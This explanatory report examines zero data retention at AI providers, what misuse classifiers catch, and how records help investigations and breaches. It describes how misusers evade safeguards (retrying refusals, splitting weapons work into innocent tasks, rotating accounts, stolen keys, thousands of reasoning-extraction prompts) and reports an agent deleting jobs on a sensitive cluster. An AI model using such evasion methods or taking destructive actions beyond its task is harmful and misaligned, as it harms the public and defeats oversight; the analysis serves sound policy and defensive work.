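# Zero data retention, willful blindness, and what AI providers know about misuse

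## What is zero data retention, and what does it switch off?

Zero data retention (ZDR) is a contractual setting under which a company that runs an AI model does not keep a business customer's inputs or the model's outputs after processing each request, subject to stated exceptions, some of them large. The company that runs the model is the provider, such as OpenAI or Anthropic, or a cloud company such as Microsoft, Amazon or Google that sells access to models on its own machines. The customer is the business that buys access, usually through an API (application programming interface), which lets its software send requests to the provider's software. The end user is the person or software agent that uses the customer's product. If a medical software firm buys access to a model so that doctors can summarize their notes, the firm is the customer and each doctor is an end user, whose name the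 provider may never learn.

Customer content is the prompts, files and images that go into the model and the answers that come out. Metadata is the other records about a request, such as the account, time, volume and payment details. ZDR is a promise about content and barely covers metadata. Providers that keep content by default do so largely for abuse monitoring, which means automated or human checks for breaches of their usage rules.

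### One request, from arrival to deletion

Suppose the doctor's note goes to OpenAI under default settings. It arrives with the customer's account key and sometimes with a code that the customer has assigned to the end user. A real-time classifier, a program that scores requests or answers for signs of misuse while the system is still processing them, then scores the note. OpenAI's *Safety checks*, a guide for developers, describes sorting requests to GPT-5 and later models by level of risk. OpenAI's *Additional safety checks for biological and cybersecurity requests* says that some requests in those fields may go through another automated check before the answer goes out, which can delay or block the answer.

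Next the model processes the note, and the hardware computes large arrays of intermediate numbers called key/value tensors, which are derived from the note but are not the note itself. OpenAI may store them in encrypted form for up to 24 hours on the machine that computed them, to avoid recomputing them if the next request opens with the same text. This is called prompt caching.

After returning an answer, a provider may keep two kinds of records, application state and abuse monitoring logs. Application state is the data a feature needs later, such as the conversation so far. OpenAI's Responses API, one of its interfaces for generating text, keeps this data for at least 30 days unless the customer turns storage off. OpenAI also generates abuse monitoring logs for all API use by default. It keeps them for up to 30 days, or longer where the law requires it or where OpenAI reasonably needs them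 to protect its services or a third party from harm. These logs may contain the prompt, the answer and data derived from them, including classifier outputs.

Microsoft gives the clearest account of how a logged prompt reaches a human reader, for the models it sells through its Azure cloud. Its software scores prompts and answers in real time and filters them at thresholds that the customer can adjust. A second system looks for recurring signs of abuse, and when it finds them it may select a sample of the customer's traffic for review, by AI models first and by employees where necessary. The automated review stores no data, but human review requires a stored copy, which Microsoft keeps in a data store divided by customer. Reviewers can open only material that was flagged or is part of a suspicious pattern. They look it up by request ID, from secured workstations, with a manager's approval.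 For models deployed in the European Economic Area, the reviewers are also located there. In *Azure OpenAI Data Retention Privacy 2025*, Singh (2025), a Microsoft employee answering a customer's question, put the storage period at up to 30 days.

In Azure's design, the stored copy exists for the human reviewer. Without human review, Azure can stop storing the copy and still do the scoring. ZDR and similar arrangements mostly work this way.

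### Modified Abuse Monitoring and ZDR

OpenAI offers two main alternatives to its default. Modified Abuse Monitoring removes customer content from the abuse logs on every endpoint (an API address that serves one function), with a rare exception for images and files. Everything else works as before, so customers can still have OpenAI store their conversations. ZDR removes content from the abuse logs in the same way but differs in application state, because it forces storage off on the two main text endpoints even when a request asks OpenAI to save the answer.

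Customers must apply for either setting through OpenAI's sales team, get prior approval and accept additional requirements. They can then turn it on for the whole organization or for individual projects. They also become responsible for keeping their users within OpenAI's policies and for meeting any legal duties to moderate and report, which shifts that work to the party that can still read the content. Some customers come to these settings because they want OpenAI to store data in a region outside the United States, which requires approval for abuse monitoring controls first. OpenAI reserves the right to withdraw particular models from either setting for a particular customer, on written notice.

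Microsoft also calls its version modified abuse monitoring. It offers this only to customers who have a Microsoft account team or belong to an eligible program. Microsoft says it is for customers who have highly sensitive data and those who "don't have the right to permit Microsoft to store" their prompts for human review. Approved customers can check that the ContentLogging property in their Azure settings is set to "false". This gives them some confirmation of the setting, but it is Microsoft's own report.

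### Four promises that run together

"We don't keep your data" can mean that the provider will not train on it, will not store it, will not let employees read it, or will not scan it by machine. In practice, some of these can be true without the others.

ZDR has almost nothing to do with training. Since March 1, 2023, OpenAI has not trained on API data unless the customer opts in. Microsoft makes a similar commitment for Azure, and so does Google in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform and zero data retention*. Customers who seek ZDR to keep their data out of training already have that protection without it.

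Storage and human review are easier to confuse, and Google Cloud blurs them in its terms for a restricted cybersecurity version of its Gemini 4 Argon model. It may log prompts and responses for up to 30 days inside the customer's own cloud environment. Customers with a negotiated Master Agreement are exempt from human review of those logs, and on that basis Google Cloud describes the logs as adhering to ZDR standards. This stretches the term a good deal, because the data is still stored. Amazon treats storage and review separately. According to AWS's *Data retention*, the guide to the settings of its Bedrock model service, an organization can accept storage for abuse detection and refuse human review, but it then loses access to any model that requires review.

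No provider in this group offers freedom from automated scanning as part of ZDR. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) promises that OpenAI will not retain prompts or responses after processing and that its staff cannot review them, but it also describes ZDR-compatible safety systems that evaluate each interaction individually. Microsoft comes closest, because customers can apply to turn its content filters partly or fully off. But that application is separate from the one for modified abuse monitoring, under which AI models may still review prompts and answers as they pass through.

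### What keeps running, and what it leaves behind

Since scoring continues, enforcement can too. If Azure's automated review finds signs of severe or recurring abuse by a customer with modified monitoring, Microsoft may limit that customer's access, or ask it to turn human review back on to lower the risk of suspension. OpenAI's ordinary procedure is similar. An organization that repeatedly reaches high risk levels gets errors and a warning email. OpenAI's *Safety checks* adds that after a high-confidence violation, OpenAI blocks the code that identifies the end user, and that the whole organization can lose access after repeated violations. Steps like these need a score and an account name, but not the text. They may not all carry over to ZDR, though. OpenAI lists one sanction, the temporary loss of access to certain models after suspicious cybersecurity activity, under a heading for organizations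 without ZDR.

Anthropic states that under ZDR it still retains the results of its safety classifiers to enforce its usage policy. OpenAI is less direct. It describes classifier outputs as metadata derived from customer content, and it says that both special settings exclude customer content from the logs. The natural reading is that OpenAI may keep the classifier scores. Its August 2026 announcement also suggests this, since it compares the limited signal that a planned monitoring system would send to OpenAI with what existing safety systems already provide. This is still an inference from OpenAI's wording, which the company could easily clarify.

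A file of scores can show that one account triggered a weapons classifier forty times in a week, but without the text of the requests, nobody can check whether they came from a terrorist or a chemistry teacher.

Anthropic may keep more than scores. Under its *API and data retention*, it may keep inputs and outputs for up to two years if its automated systems flag a chat or session, even for ZDR customers. For ordinary customers, Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* gives the same two years for flagged content and up to seven for classifier scores. A ZDR customer and an ordinary one may therefore end up in much the same position for flagged material, and a classifier's output determines whether "zero" applies. OpenAI makes a narrower exception for images that its scanner flags as possible child sexual abuse material (CSAM), which it keeps under every setting.

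### Features that store data anyway

Some features cannot work without storage. A batch job, in which a customer submits thousands of requests and collects the answers later, has to store those answers until then. OpenAI excludes batches, uploaded files, searchable document stores, fine-tuning jobs and saved conversations from ZDR. Anthropic also excludes its equivalents. It keeps batch data for 29 days, the contents of code-execution containers for up to 30 days, and files until the customer deletes them or they expire. Google Cloud stores queries for up to three days when a customer grounds answers in Google Search, and prompts and outputs for 30 days when the source is Google Maps. Customers who use those features cannot turn that storage off.

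Providers keep some other data for minutes or hours. OpenAI holds responses for roughly ten minutes when a request runs in the background, and audio outputs for an hour. When a customer writes a template to set the format of an answer, Anthropic caches the template, but not the answer, for up to 24 hours after the template's last use.

Prompt caches are harder to classify. Anthropic keeps cached tensors only in memory, deletes them promptly when they expire, and does not count this as storing prompts. Google Cloud also starts in memory, but for supported Gemini models it moves derived cache data to durable storage when memory runs out. Both kinds of cache are on by default and last at most 24 hours. Customers whose policies forbid any storage at rest have to switch off the durable one themselves.

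A customer with a ZDR contract can therefore leave copies behind by accident, and how easily depends on the provider. Amazon rejects a request with an error if the account is set to zero retention and the model requires storage. OpenAI overrides the request's storage setting on its text endpoints. Anthropic lets ZDR customers use features that ZDR doesn't cover, and treats this as their choice to step outside the arrangement for that data, but it generally blocks such calls for customers under HIPAA, the US health privacy law. On Google Cloud's Interactions API, storage is on unless the developer turns it off, so a mistake in one line of code at the medical software firm could leave copies behind.

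The table gives the other four companies' terms as of autumn 2026, except for Azure's, which are as of May. Some of the Bedrock details come from AWS's *Amazon Bedrock abuse detection*.

| Service | Content kept for abuse checks by default | Route to zero retention | What remains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, Claude API | Up to 30 days; flagged content up to 2 years | Anthropic's approval, one organization at a time | Classifier results; flagged content; 30-day retention for the Fable and Mythos models unless Anthropic authorizes otherwise |
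| Microsoft Azure | Flagged samples for human review, up to 30 days | Application, for customers with an account team or in an eligible program | Automated review; limits on access |
| AWS, Amazon Bedrock | Depends on the model: nothing for Claude Opus 4.8, flagged traffic for most OpenAI models, all traffic for Claude Fable (up to 30 days in the last two cases) | Customer sets the mode to "none"; models that need retention become unavailable without special approval | Automated abuse detection, including CSAM checks |
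| Google Cloud | Flagged prompts for most Gemini models, up to 90 days; all content for Claude Fable and Mythos and recent GPT models, up to 30 days | Master Agreement for most Gemini models, plus the customer's own settings; the model maker's approval for the others | Logs from Search and Maps grounding, if used |

The same model can therefore come with different terms depending on who sells it, and an account can have zero retention for one model and a 30-day log for another. The statement "We have ZDR" is incomplete without the model, the feature and the seller.

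### Purpose, knowledge, recklessness, negligence

All of this affects what people at a provider can find out about a customer, and legal responsibility often depends on what they know. American criminal law commonly ranks four states of mind, which the American Law Institute set out in its Model Penal Code of 1962. Suppose a gang produces phishing emails with a customer's writing app, which uses a provider's model. The provider's managers act with purpose if they want the fraud to succeed, perhaps because they take a share of the proceeds. They act with knowledge if they don't want this but are aware that the gang is using the model for fraud and keep serving it. The law may also treat willful blindness, which is believing that something is probably true and deliberately avoiding confirmation, as knowledge. The managers are reckless if they see a substantial and unjustifiable risk, say from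 a long run of high fraud scores on the account, and consciously disregard it. They are negligent if they never think of the risk although a reasonable provider would have noticed it. Criminal negligence requires a gross departure from ordinary care, while a civil claim for damages usually requires only a failure to take ordinary care.

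## What misuse can a provider catch without keeping records?

Real-time classifiers keep running under ZDR and can catch misuse that is recognizable from a single request. They can also catch misuse that is recognizable only from a whole conversation if the app sends the earlier turns with each new message, as many apps do. They are bad at catching misuse spread over several sessions or accounts. That requires cross-request detection, which looks for misuse in many requests taken together, so the provider has to remember something about the earlier requests, though in the simplest cases this is only two numbers.

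### What a real-time classifier can stop

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) covers operations that the company broke up between December 2025 and August 2026. In one of them, Anthropic's biology classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application, along with every related exchange. The applicants planned to alter the mosquito-borne chikungunya virus in ways related to how it spreads and evades immunity. In another case, a researcher spent weeks planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Anthropic's classifiers block such work on its stronger models, so the researcher ended up using the weakest ones, whose help Anthropic judged to be mostly clerical.

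Blocking can also move misuse elsewhere. The Chinese AI company Zhipu tried to copy the cybersecurity skills of Claude Fable, then gave up and turned to an older Claude model and a rival American model. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's employees switched because they thought those models had weaker safeguards.

Single-request checks work best on people who are open about what they want. One Iranian operation was building spyware for use against people inside Iran, and Claude refused nine in ten of its openly malicious requests. The refusals may have come from the model itself and not from a separate classifier, but both assess only the input they are given. When the same operation broke its work into smaller pieces, the safeguards became less consistent.

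Classifiers also struggle when a request could serve either a good or a bad purpose. A customer of an unauthorized reseller had Claude Opus 5 draft an entire grant application, in about an hour, on how orthopoxviruses, the group that includes smallpox, disable the immune system. The plan was to weaken a virus by removing a gene. The same knowledge could help someone strengthen a virus, but the classifiers let the application through. Two projects on venoms and toxins also went ahead largely unimpeded. Anthropic had designed the classifiers to work this way, because they were meant to keep novices away from known weapons. Anthropic concludes that in highly technical fields like these, "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

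A stricter setting would stop more of this work, but also a lot of ordinary biology. Anthropic later retrained Fable 5's biology classifier to trigger on many fewer harmless requests.

Real-time classifiers also depend on records, because providers improve them by studying past cases. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used the company's programming tool, Claude Code, to steal data from at least 17 organizations and extort them. After investigating, Anthropic began building a classifier for that kind of activity. A provider therefore screens a ZDR customer's traffic with classifiers it improved partly by reading other people's traffic. If every customer had ZDR, the classifiers would keep running but would probably improve more slowly.

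### Misuse that looks harmless one request at a time

The simplest way around a filter that keeps no records is to try again. If it stops 90% of attempts, and each attempt is independent, someone who tries ten times has a 65% chance of getting at least one through. Real misusers can do better because they learn from each refusal. One AI lab tested more than 12,000 requests, each using a different technique to make Claude reveal its reasoning. The lab wanted this material for distillation, or training one model on another's output. The great majority of attempts failed, but the lab built a larger campaign on the few that worked. A reviewer might dismiss one of those requests, but the whole series is clearly an attempt to extract Claude's reasoning. People also do this by hand. When the operators of an election-manipulation platform aimed at Malaysia met refusals, they negotiated milder wording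 and kept building the same thing.

Other misusers split a harmful project into innocent-looking tasks. A group in northern Yemen used Claude to write guidance software for rockets and missiles, and divided the work so that no single session revealed its purpose. Anthropic's safeguards blocked many of the requests but not all. The group test-fired a guided rocket, apparently without success, and within hours asked Claude what had gone wrong.

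A harder case involves a procurement manager at a Moscow design bureau who asked Claude for price quotes, tender documents and lists of suppliers, all routine office requests. Together they were part of an attempt to get goods with military uses around European trade controls. Anthropic presents this as an example of requests that each seem mundane, but the manager also used Claude to write briefings that openly described the plan as a way to evade the controls. Anyone who read one of those briefings could have recognized the plan without seeing the earlier requests. So the case supports keeping records, but it also suggests that a better real-time classifier might have caught the plan.

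Another operation could not have been detected even from a full conversation. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude played thousands of invented people. In two weeks of April 2026, these personas talked to at least 25,000 users, who thought everyone on the service was human. The instructions available to a classifier looked like those of an ordinary companion or role-play app. According to Anthropic, the deception and the money-making were not visible in any exchange.

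Coordinated accounts cause a similar problem, because each one may look like a normal customer. Anthropic attributes the largest distillation campaign against it to operators affiliated with Alibaba. At its peak, the campaign sent nearly 3 million exchanges a day from more than 3,500 fraudulent accounts. That averages fewer than 900 a day per account, which one busy software agent could plausibly produce. On a much smaller scale, one person in Bangladesh rotated through 29 accounts to mass-produce fake political news. A single account can also serve many customers. The orthopoxvirus application came from an account that a reseller was using for more than a dozen unrelated customers, and a provider that treated the account as one person would have mixed up all their records.

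### Stolen keys

An API key is a secret code that identifies a customer's software to the provider. Anyone who steals one can send requests at the customer's expense, and those requests will appear to come from the customer. Affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for large data thefts and extortion, stole API keys from companies they broke into. They used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations, including a French retail chain. In a separate campaign, a lone French-speaking activist spent a month attacking European political parties, media and think tanks using only stolen keys. The activist mixed these requests with the key owners' own traffic and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets.

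ZDR applies to an account or project, not to the person using it, so someone who steals a ZDR customer's key also gets that customer's privacy. The provider can't look back to see when the traffic changed or what the thief did before anyone noticed.

The customer may also be the victim. A security blogger's summary, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), highlights a passage where Anthropic describes attackers using a compromised account or key against the customer's own systems, data, employees or customers. Anthropic says it caught several of these attacks only by looking across many requests over time. This is probably the best reason for a customer to want its provider to keep some records, although the published evidence gives no count more exact than "several".

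### Ten flags in a hundred requests

A made-up example shows why looking across requests helps so much. Suppose that one account in 10,000 belongs to a misuser, and that a warning sign, such as a high score from a weapons classifier, appears in 10% of a misuser's requests and 1% of an ordinary user's.

A misuser's request is ten times as likely to be flagged as an ordinary user's, so a single flag raises the chance of misuse from 0.01% to about 0.1%. If the provider banned every account whose first request was flagged, it would ban about a thousand ordinary users for each misuser.

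Now suppose the provider looks at 100 requests from one account and finds ten flags. Each flag multiplies the odds of misuse by 10 (0.10 ÷ 0.01). Each of the 90 unflagged requests multiplies them by about 0.909 (0.90 ÷ 0.99), because misusers' requests are slightly less likely to go unflagged than other people's. The combined factor is 10¹⁰ × 0.909⁹⁰, or about 1.9 million. The odds started at 1 to 9,999 and are now about 188 to 1, a probability of 99.5%. This holds only if the requests are independent, meaning that one flag doesn't make the next more likely for the same kind of user.

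The probability climbs very steeply near the end:

| Flags in 100 requests | Chance that the account belongs to a misuser |
|---|---|
| 5 | 0.1% |
| 6 | 1.3% |
| 7 | 12% |
| 8 | 61% |
| 9 | 94% |
| 10 | 99.5% |

A single flag in 100 requests would count in the user's favor, since that is the ordinary rate. So the provider needs to know both how many requests the account sent and how many triggered the flag.

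The provider would need to keep only two running totals per account, with no prompts or answers. Anthropic already keeps classifier results under zero data retention, and OpenAI may too. The usual claim that a provider must keep content to detect misuse across requests is therefore too strong. The provider does need to keep some data between requests, but in a case like this it can be very little.

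### Where the count breaks down

The example is friendly to counting, however, and small changes to it cause trouble.

Shared accounts make individual misusers hard to detect. Suppose a customer has 1,000 end users who send 100 requests each. If all are ordinary users, the provider should expect about 1,000 flags, give or take 30 or so by chance. If one of them is a misuser instead, the expected total rises by nine, which is too small a change to distinguish from chance. The provider would need a separate count for each end user, which is possible if the customer sends end-user codes with its requests. Separate counts also fail if a thief has taken over the customer's key, because the thief can send any code.

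A single phrase can also cause many flags. If a customer's app puts the same instructions in front of every request, and a phrase in them happens to trigger the classifier, all 100 requests may be flagged. The other 99 flags add no information to the first, and a person who could read one of the requests would see the mistake in seconds.

The hardest problem is that some legitimate users are flagged as often as misusers. Suppose that one account in 1,000 belongs to a researcher in toxicology or computer security, and that 10% of requests are flagged for researchers and misusers alike. There are then ten such researchers for every misuser. An account with ten flags in 100 requests almost certainly belongs to one or the other, but the chance that it belongs to a misuser is only about 9%. Counting more flags won't help, because both groups are flagged at the same rate. To tell them apart, the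 provider has to learn more about who the user is or what the requests were for.

### Telling research from attack

The chikungunya case is one example. The classifier had already stopped the request, but Anthropic investigated further because the application gave the impression of civilian research, while the work was to take place at a military institute. The classifier's score alone would not have included either fact.

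*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) provides broader evidence about cyberattackers, drawn from 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations. It summarized each account's activity, and the researchers matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalog of hacking techniques, which produced 13,873 observations. They also gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100 by adding together the threat the person posed, how much the model contributed, and the actual or possible damage.

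An account's risk score correlated only weakly (0.27) with the number of techniques it used. The median account used 16, and several low-risk accounts used more than 30. The highest-scoring actor, a group whose espionage campaign Anthropic had disrupted in November 2025, used 30. The group stood out because it had connected Claude to hacking tools and let it carry out long stretches of the attack by itself. Guru and colleagues conclude that the riskiest actors often look ordinary in the type and volume of what they do.

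The finding suggests that a simple tally can identify a group of suspicious accounts and still be poor at picking out the worst of them. The people who built the risk score had detailed summaries of what each account had done. The study doesn't prove that counting classifier flags would fail, because a technique in a catalog is different from a flag. A good enough classifier might flag the self-running attack directly, and Anthropic says it is working on such signals.

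The study also found that the share of accounts at medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though it notes that better detection may explain part of the rise. The study is also limited in what it can show about ZDR. Its 832 accounts were a subset of the banned accounts, chosen because Anthropic knew enough about what those users had done. Accounts whose content Anthropic had never kept would have been hard to include in such a sample.

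### Clearing false alarms

Having the text also helps a provider discover its mistakes, and at the current scale of enforcement even rare mistakes affect many people. Anthropic (2026) reports that it banned 11.4 million accounts from January to June 2026, received 398,000 appeals and overturned 42,000 bans. For the previous six months, Anthropic (2026) had reported 1.45 million bans, 52,000 appeals and 1,700 reversals. Bans increased almost eightfold, and the share of appeals that succeeded rose from about 3% to 11%.

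The higher success rate for appeals could mean that Anthropic's systems made more mistakes, or that its reviewers became more willing to admit them. The 42,000 reversals come to about 0.4% of bans, but that isn't the error rate, since most banned users never appealed and some of those may have been innocent. Many others presumably ran throwaway accounts and opened new ones. Anthropic also bans people for using Claude from countries it doesn't serve, which may have nothing to do with what they typed. It gives no breakdown by reason or retention setting.

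Still, someone had to decide 398,000 appeals, which is much easier with the flagged text. A reviewer can quickly clear a chemistry teacher after reading the lesson plans that triggered a weapons classifier. Anthropic may be able to do this even for ZDR customers because of its exception for flagged content. A provider that kept nothing would have to ask the customer for the text or trust its classifier.

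### Rechecking old traffic

Stored content also lets a provider review past traffic after it discovers that its safeguards were not working. Anthropic had to do this in 2026 with traffic from contractors, not customers. The fullest available account is The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026), which describes Anthropic's August 14 Risk Report.

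About 50,000 people had access to Claude through platforms that Anthropic used to collect human feedback on its models. Outside vendors vetted them, often poorly. From May 2025 to April 2026, the classifiers meant to block help with biological weapons did not run on any of this traffic, about 133 million exchanges. A setting intended only for internal use had turned off both the blocking and the logging of anything the classifiers would have flagged.

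A stored count of flags would not have helped here, because the counter was off too, but Anthropic still had the transcripts. It had Claude Sonnet 5 check everything the people had typed for harmful biological content, and the model marked 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, who used the same platforms, and 378 came from red-teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful answers. Staff read the remaining 62, plus 30 randomly chosen red-teaming transcripts. They found a handful of conversations that could have served either a good or a bad purpose, but no clear misuse.

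This is reassuring up to a point. Staff read 92 transcripts, and the result for the rest depends on how well Sonnet 5 spotted trouble. Anthropic also relied on most of the conversations being short, since it thinks serious help with a weapon would take sustained work. According to The Next Web, the company said the discovery made it more likely that there were similar problems it didn't know about.

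Without the transcripts, Anthropic could have said only that it had no evidence of misuse, which would have been true whether or not any had occurred. Even if this had been ordinary API traffic with 30-day retention, the transcripts from about ten of the eleven months would already have been deleted when Anthropic found the fault.

Other reviews have worked the same way. Anthropic reviewed 141,006 test runs of its own models and found three security incidents. In a follow-up letter to the company, the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, asked about the review and whether those were the only incidents. Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to institutions of hostile states and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, and some had possible military uses.

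A provider can keep records and never look at them. Anthropic checks all of its internal traffic in some categories and very little in others. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* lists sampling rates as low as 0.2% for one large category and 0.02% for another. In one incident, an employee using Claude without logging started an AI agent that deleted a large number of jobs on a sensitive computing cluster. Anthropic learned of the agent from the damage. It believes the agent was trying to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

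### How many cases would ZDR have hidden?

No published figure shows how much misuse a provider can catch without keeping records. Anthropic's September report contains one case in which ZDR clearly played a part, the chikungunya case. The blocked request led investigators to a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it. The platform used a ZDR service to hide the content, but its developers also used Claude outside that service to build the platform, and Anthropic could see that work. Anthropic writes that the blocked request "would have normally been routed" through the platform, which suggests that it came by a more visible route. If so, Anthropic found the operation partly because the people running it were careless.

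Anthropic banned the accounts in May 2026. The developers returned within days, and the scientists kept using Claude through companies that had ZDR. The case shows that people use ZDR to hide and that a provider may discover this anyway, but it can't show how many similar platforms avoided the same mistake.

The other cases are also inconclusive. Anthropic says a few began with tips from outsiders and attributes most of the rest to internal detection or investigation. It usually doesn't say whether the first clue was a real-time score, a pattern in the metadata or a stored conversation. It also chose the cases because they were notable and says they are not typical, so the share that depended on stored text can't be applied to misuse in general.

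Anthropic has an interest in the answer, too. It argues in the same report that safe access to advanced biology requires "the rudimentary observability provided by data retention," and it now asks ZDR customers to accept 30-day retention if they want its designated models. That rule applies to Fable and the Mythos models, but apart from one distillation case, none of the misuse in the report involved them. Anthropic credits their stronger safeguards for the absence of cyberattack cases. If that is right, real-time checks did much to prevent misuse of the same models for which the company insists on records. The models may also have attracted misuse that Anthropic hasn't found.

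A provider could use its closed cases to estimate how much of the misuse it has caught would be noticeable without stored text. It could take a random sample, remove the text, and ask investigators who hadn't worked on those cases how many they would have noticed from scores and metadata alone. The estimate would leave out misuse that nobody ever detected, but it would be more useful than a handful of chosen examples.

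## What do customers gain from zero retention, and do the promises hold?

The records that help a provider investigate misuse also put honest customers at risk. Thieves can steal them, courts can demand them, employees can read them, and the provider can later use them for new purposes. ZDR protects past requests from all of this if the provider keeps nothing. But someone can still copy a request while the provider is handling it, and customers can rarely check that the provider kept nothing. In November 2026, researchers reported thieves inside three AI companies, and the Chinese AI company MiniMax admitted storing links from requests that customers had flagged as ZDR.

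### What customers gain

Suppose the medical software firm sends 10,000 doctors' notes a day to a provider that keeps them for 30 days. A thief who gets into the provider's systems for one day can take the 300,000 notes in storage and the 10,000 that arrive that day. Under ZDR the thief can take only that day's 10,000. The firm gets this protection without having to judge how well the provider guards its storage.

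Something similar happened at Together AI, which runs other developers' models for customers. Faisal (2026) reports in *Together AI Says Its Own Coding Agent Leaked Customer Prompts* that the company saved samples of customers' prompts during routine software testing in June and July 2026. One of its AI coding agents then put a credential for the private store into a public code repository, and an outsider downloaded the samples. Together AI says it had authorization to collect them, but that didn't prevent the leak. Fireworks AI, which is in the same business, disclosed a breach that exposed some users' chats with Notion AI (Ofonagoro, *Fireworks AI Breach Exposes Notion AI Chat Transcripts*, 2026), and many of those users had probably never heard of Fireworks.

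A provider can also change how it uses text it has already stored. In August 2025 Anthropic changed its consumer terms so that it could train on chats unless the user opted out, including old conversations if the user resumed them. The new terms didn't apply to business customers, whose contracts are harder to change, but ZDR would protect them even if a future owner of the provider wanted to use their text differently.

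Many business customers handle other people's secrets. US lawyers have an ethical duty to make reasonable efforts to protect client information from unauthorized access. Hospitals need a contract with any company that handles patient records for them, and after most breaches they must tell the patients, even if the breach happened at that company. Banks must oversee outside companies that hold their customers' data. None of these rules specifically requires ZDR, and a hospital may lawfully let a provider store records under the right contract. But the client or patient usually has no say in choosing the provider and would bear much of the harm from a leak.

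Other secrets are purely commercial or scientific. According to *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies*, the ARC Prize Foundation, which tests the reasoning of AI models, declined to run its verified tests on Claude Fable 5 because Anthropic's 30-day retention rule would have exposed its private questions.

ZDR removes only the provider's copy. The medical software firm probably keeps the notes in its own files, where a thief or a court can still obtain them.

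### The New York Times preservation order

The New York Times sued OpenAI and Microsoft for copyright infringement in December 2023. The Times and other news publishers wanted to find ChatGPT answers that reproduced their articles, and argued that OpenAI was deleting evidence. On May 13, 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang of the federal court in Manhattan ordered OpenAI to preserve and set apart, until further notice, all the output logs it would otherwise delete. The order applied even when a user had asked for deletion or a privacy law required it. OpenAI objected, but District Judge Sidney Stein upheld the order in June.

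The order covered the Free, Plus, Pro and Team versions of ChatGPT and ordinary API traffic. A business that expected OpenAI to delete its API prompts after 30 days therefore no longer had a deletion date. This probably didn't breach its contract, since OpenAI's terms allow longer storage where the law requires it. ChatGPT Enterprise and ChatGPT Edu, the versions for large organizations and universities, were exempt. The order also didn't affect API customers with ZDR. *Comparing OpenAI and Anthropic’s Data Retention Policies* recounts that OpenAI said it had never had their data, so there were no logs of it to preserve.

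OpenAI's general duty to preserve new logs ended on September 26, 2025, after about four and a half months, under an agreement that Judge Wang approved in October. OpenAI still had to keep the logs it had already set aside, and to continue preserving logs from accounts linked to web domains that the publishers had flagged. In November Judge Wang also ordered OpenAI to give the publishers 20 million consumer ChatGPT conversations, with identifying details removed, from users who were not parties to the suit. Judge Stein upheld that order in January 2026.

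ZDR might not always work as well in court. In *Columbia Pictures v. Bunnell* (2007), film studios sued TorrentSpy, a site for finding shared files, many of them pirated. The site had turned off logging, but a federal court in California ordered it to start saving records of users' requests, with their internet addresses masked, reasoning that the data already existed briefly in the server's working memory. Prompts also pass through a provider's memory, so a plaintiff could cite the case in asking a judge to make a provider log its ZDR traffic. But this is only one trial court's ruling on unusual facts, and such an order couldn't recover past prompts.

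### Two million planted secrets

Dragos, a company that protects industrial computer systems, ran the largest public test of these promises. *Three breaches, endless leaks* (Moore, 2026) reports that the company planted secrets in about two million prompts. HD Moore, its chief research officer, and his team sent the prompts to widely used AI services between July and November 2026.

Each prompt contained a unique web link and unique login credentials, including working keys to Amazon Web Services (AWS) accounts. The accounts were empty and recorded everything anyone did with the keys. Security researchers call this kind of bait a canary. Any use of a link or credential meant that a person or program had read the prompt containing it. Dragos could then look up the model, route and privacy setting used for that prompt.

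The team also traced where requests went. According to KBY Technologies' *Dragos Canary Prompts Found Theft at Three AI Providers*, each request included a link to an image on Dragos's server, and any system that fetched the image revealed its own address. Slightly broken requests produced error messages that exposed the chain of companies passing the requests along. Dragos traced about 2,000 routes this way, and several hundred included a system it couldn't identify.

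The bait exposed thieves at three hosting companies, which run models for customers. None of the three knew until Dragos told them, and the earliest breach began in mid-July. In the largest breach, thieves took every request that Dragos sent during a few short windows in late October. Those requests contained a couple of hundred AWS keys, and the thieves tried some of them within hours. One group had apparently broken into two of the companies at once, because it used secrets from both together on a single rented server. Dragos believes the thieves almost certainly also copied real customers' requests, which the companies were processing too, as Constantin reported in *Dragos planted 2m secrets in AI prompts and caught 3 hacked providers* (2026).

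In the two smaller breaches, some of the stolen requests carried a ZDR flag, but the companies may still have kept their promise not to store them. In the largest breach, some of the stolen keys came from requests that the company had rejected before any model ran, so Dragos infers that the thieves were copying traffic as it arrived. If that also happened at the other two companies, they could have lost the ZDR requests without storing them. In the medical example, ZDR would have protected the 300,000 stored notes but not the 10,000 new ones, and a thief who stayed for a month would have collected as many notes as the 30-day log held.

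### Links that came back

Dragos's findings about an unnamed Chinese AI lab are harder to explain as theft. From July to October, the lab's systems opened the planted links in over half of the prompts that Dragos sent to the lab's models. The share was about two-thirds for requests flagged as ZDR or "no data collection", so the flags evidently didn't prevent this.

Fetching a link doesn't prove storage, because a program can do it while processing the request. But KBY Technologies describes a link that someone posted in a workplace chat 24 days after Dragos had sent it. Within two minutes, people opened it on three desktop computers and three phones in Beijing and Shanghai. Dragos had given the provider only the first eight characters, so whoever posted the link must have found the rest in a stored copy. According to KBY Technologies, this was a copy of the full prompt, but a saved list of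 links would have been enough.

MiniMax described a list of that kind on November 24. *Data processing incidents at the inference providers behind OpenRouter* (2026) summarizes the company's notice, which says its security monitoring extracted links from some requests that other companies had forwarded, stored them in security logs and opened some of them automatically. Some of the requests carried a ZDR flag. MiniMax says it recorded only links and internet addresses, and found no sign that prompts or answers had reached third parties. It has since deleted the links and switched off the mechanism on the forwarding routes it has confirmed. Even by its own account, MiniMax kept part of what customers had typed, and that part can be sensitive because a private link to a shared document may open for anyone who has it.

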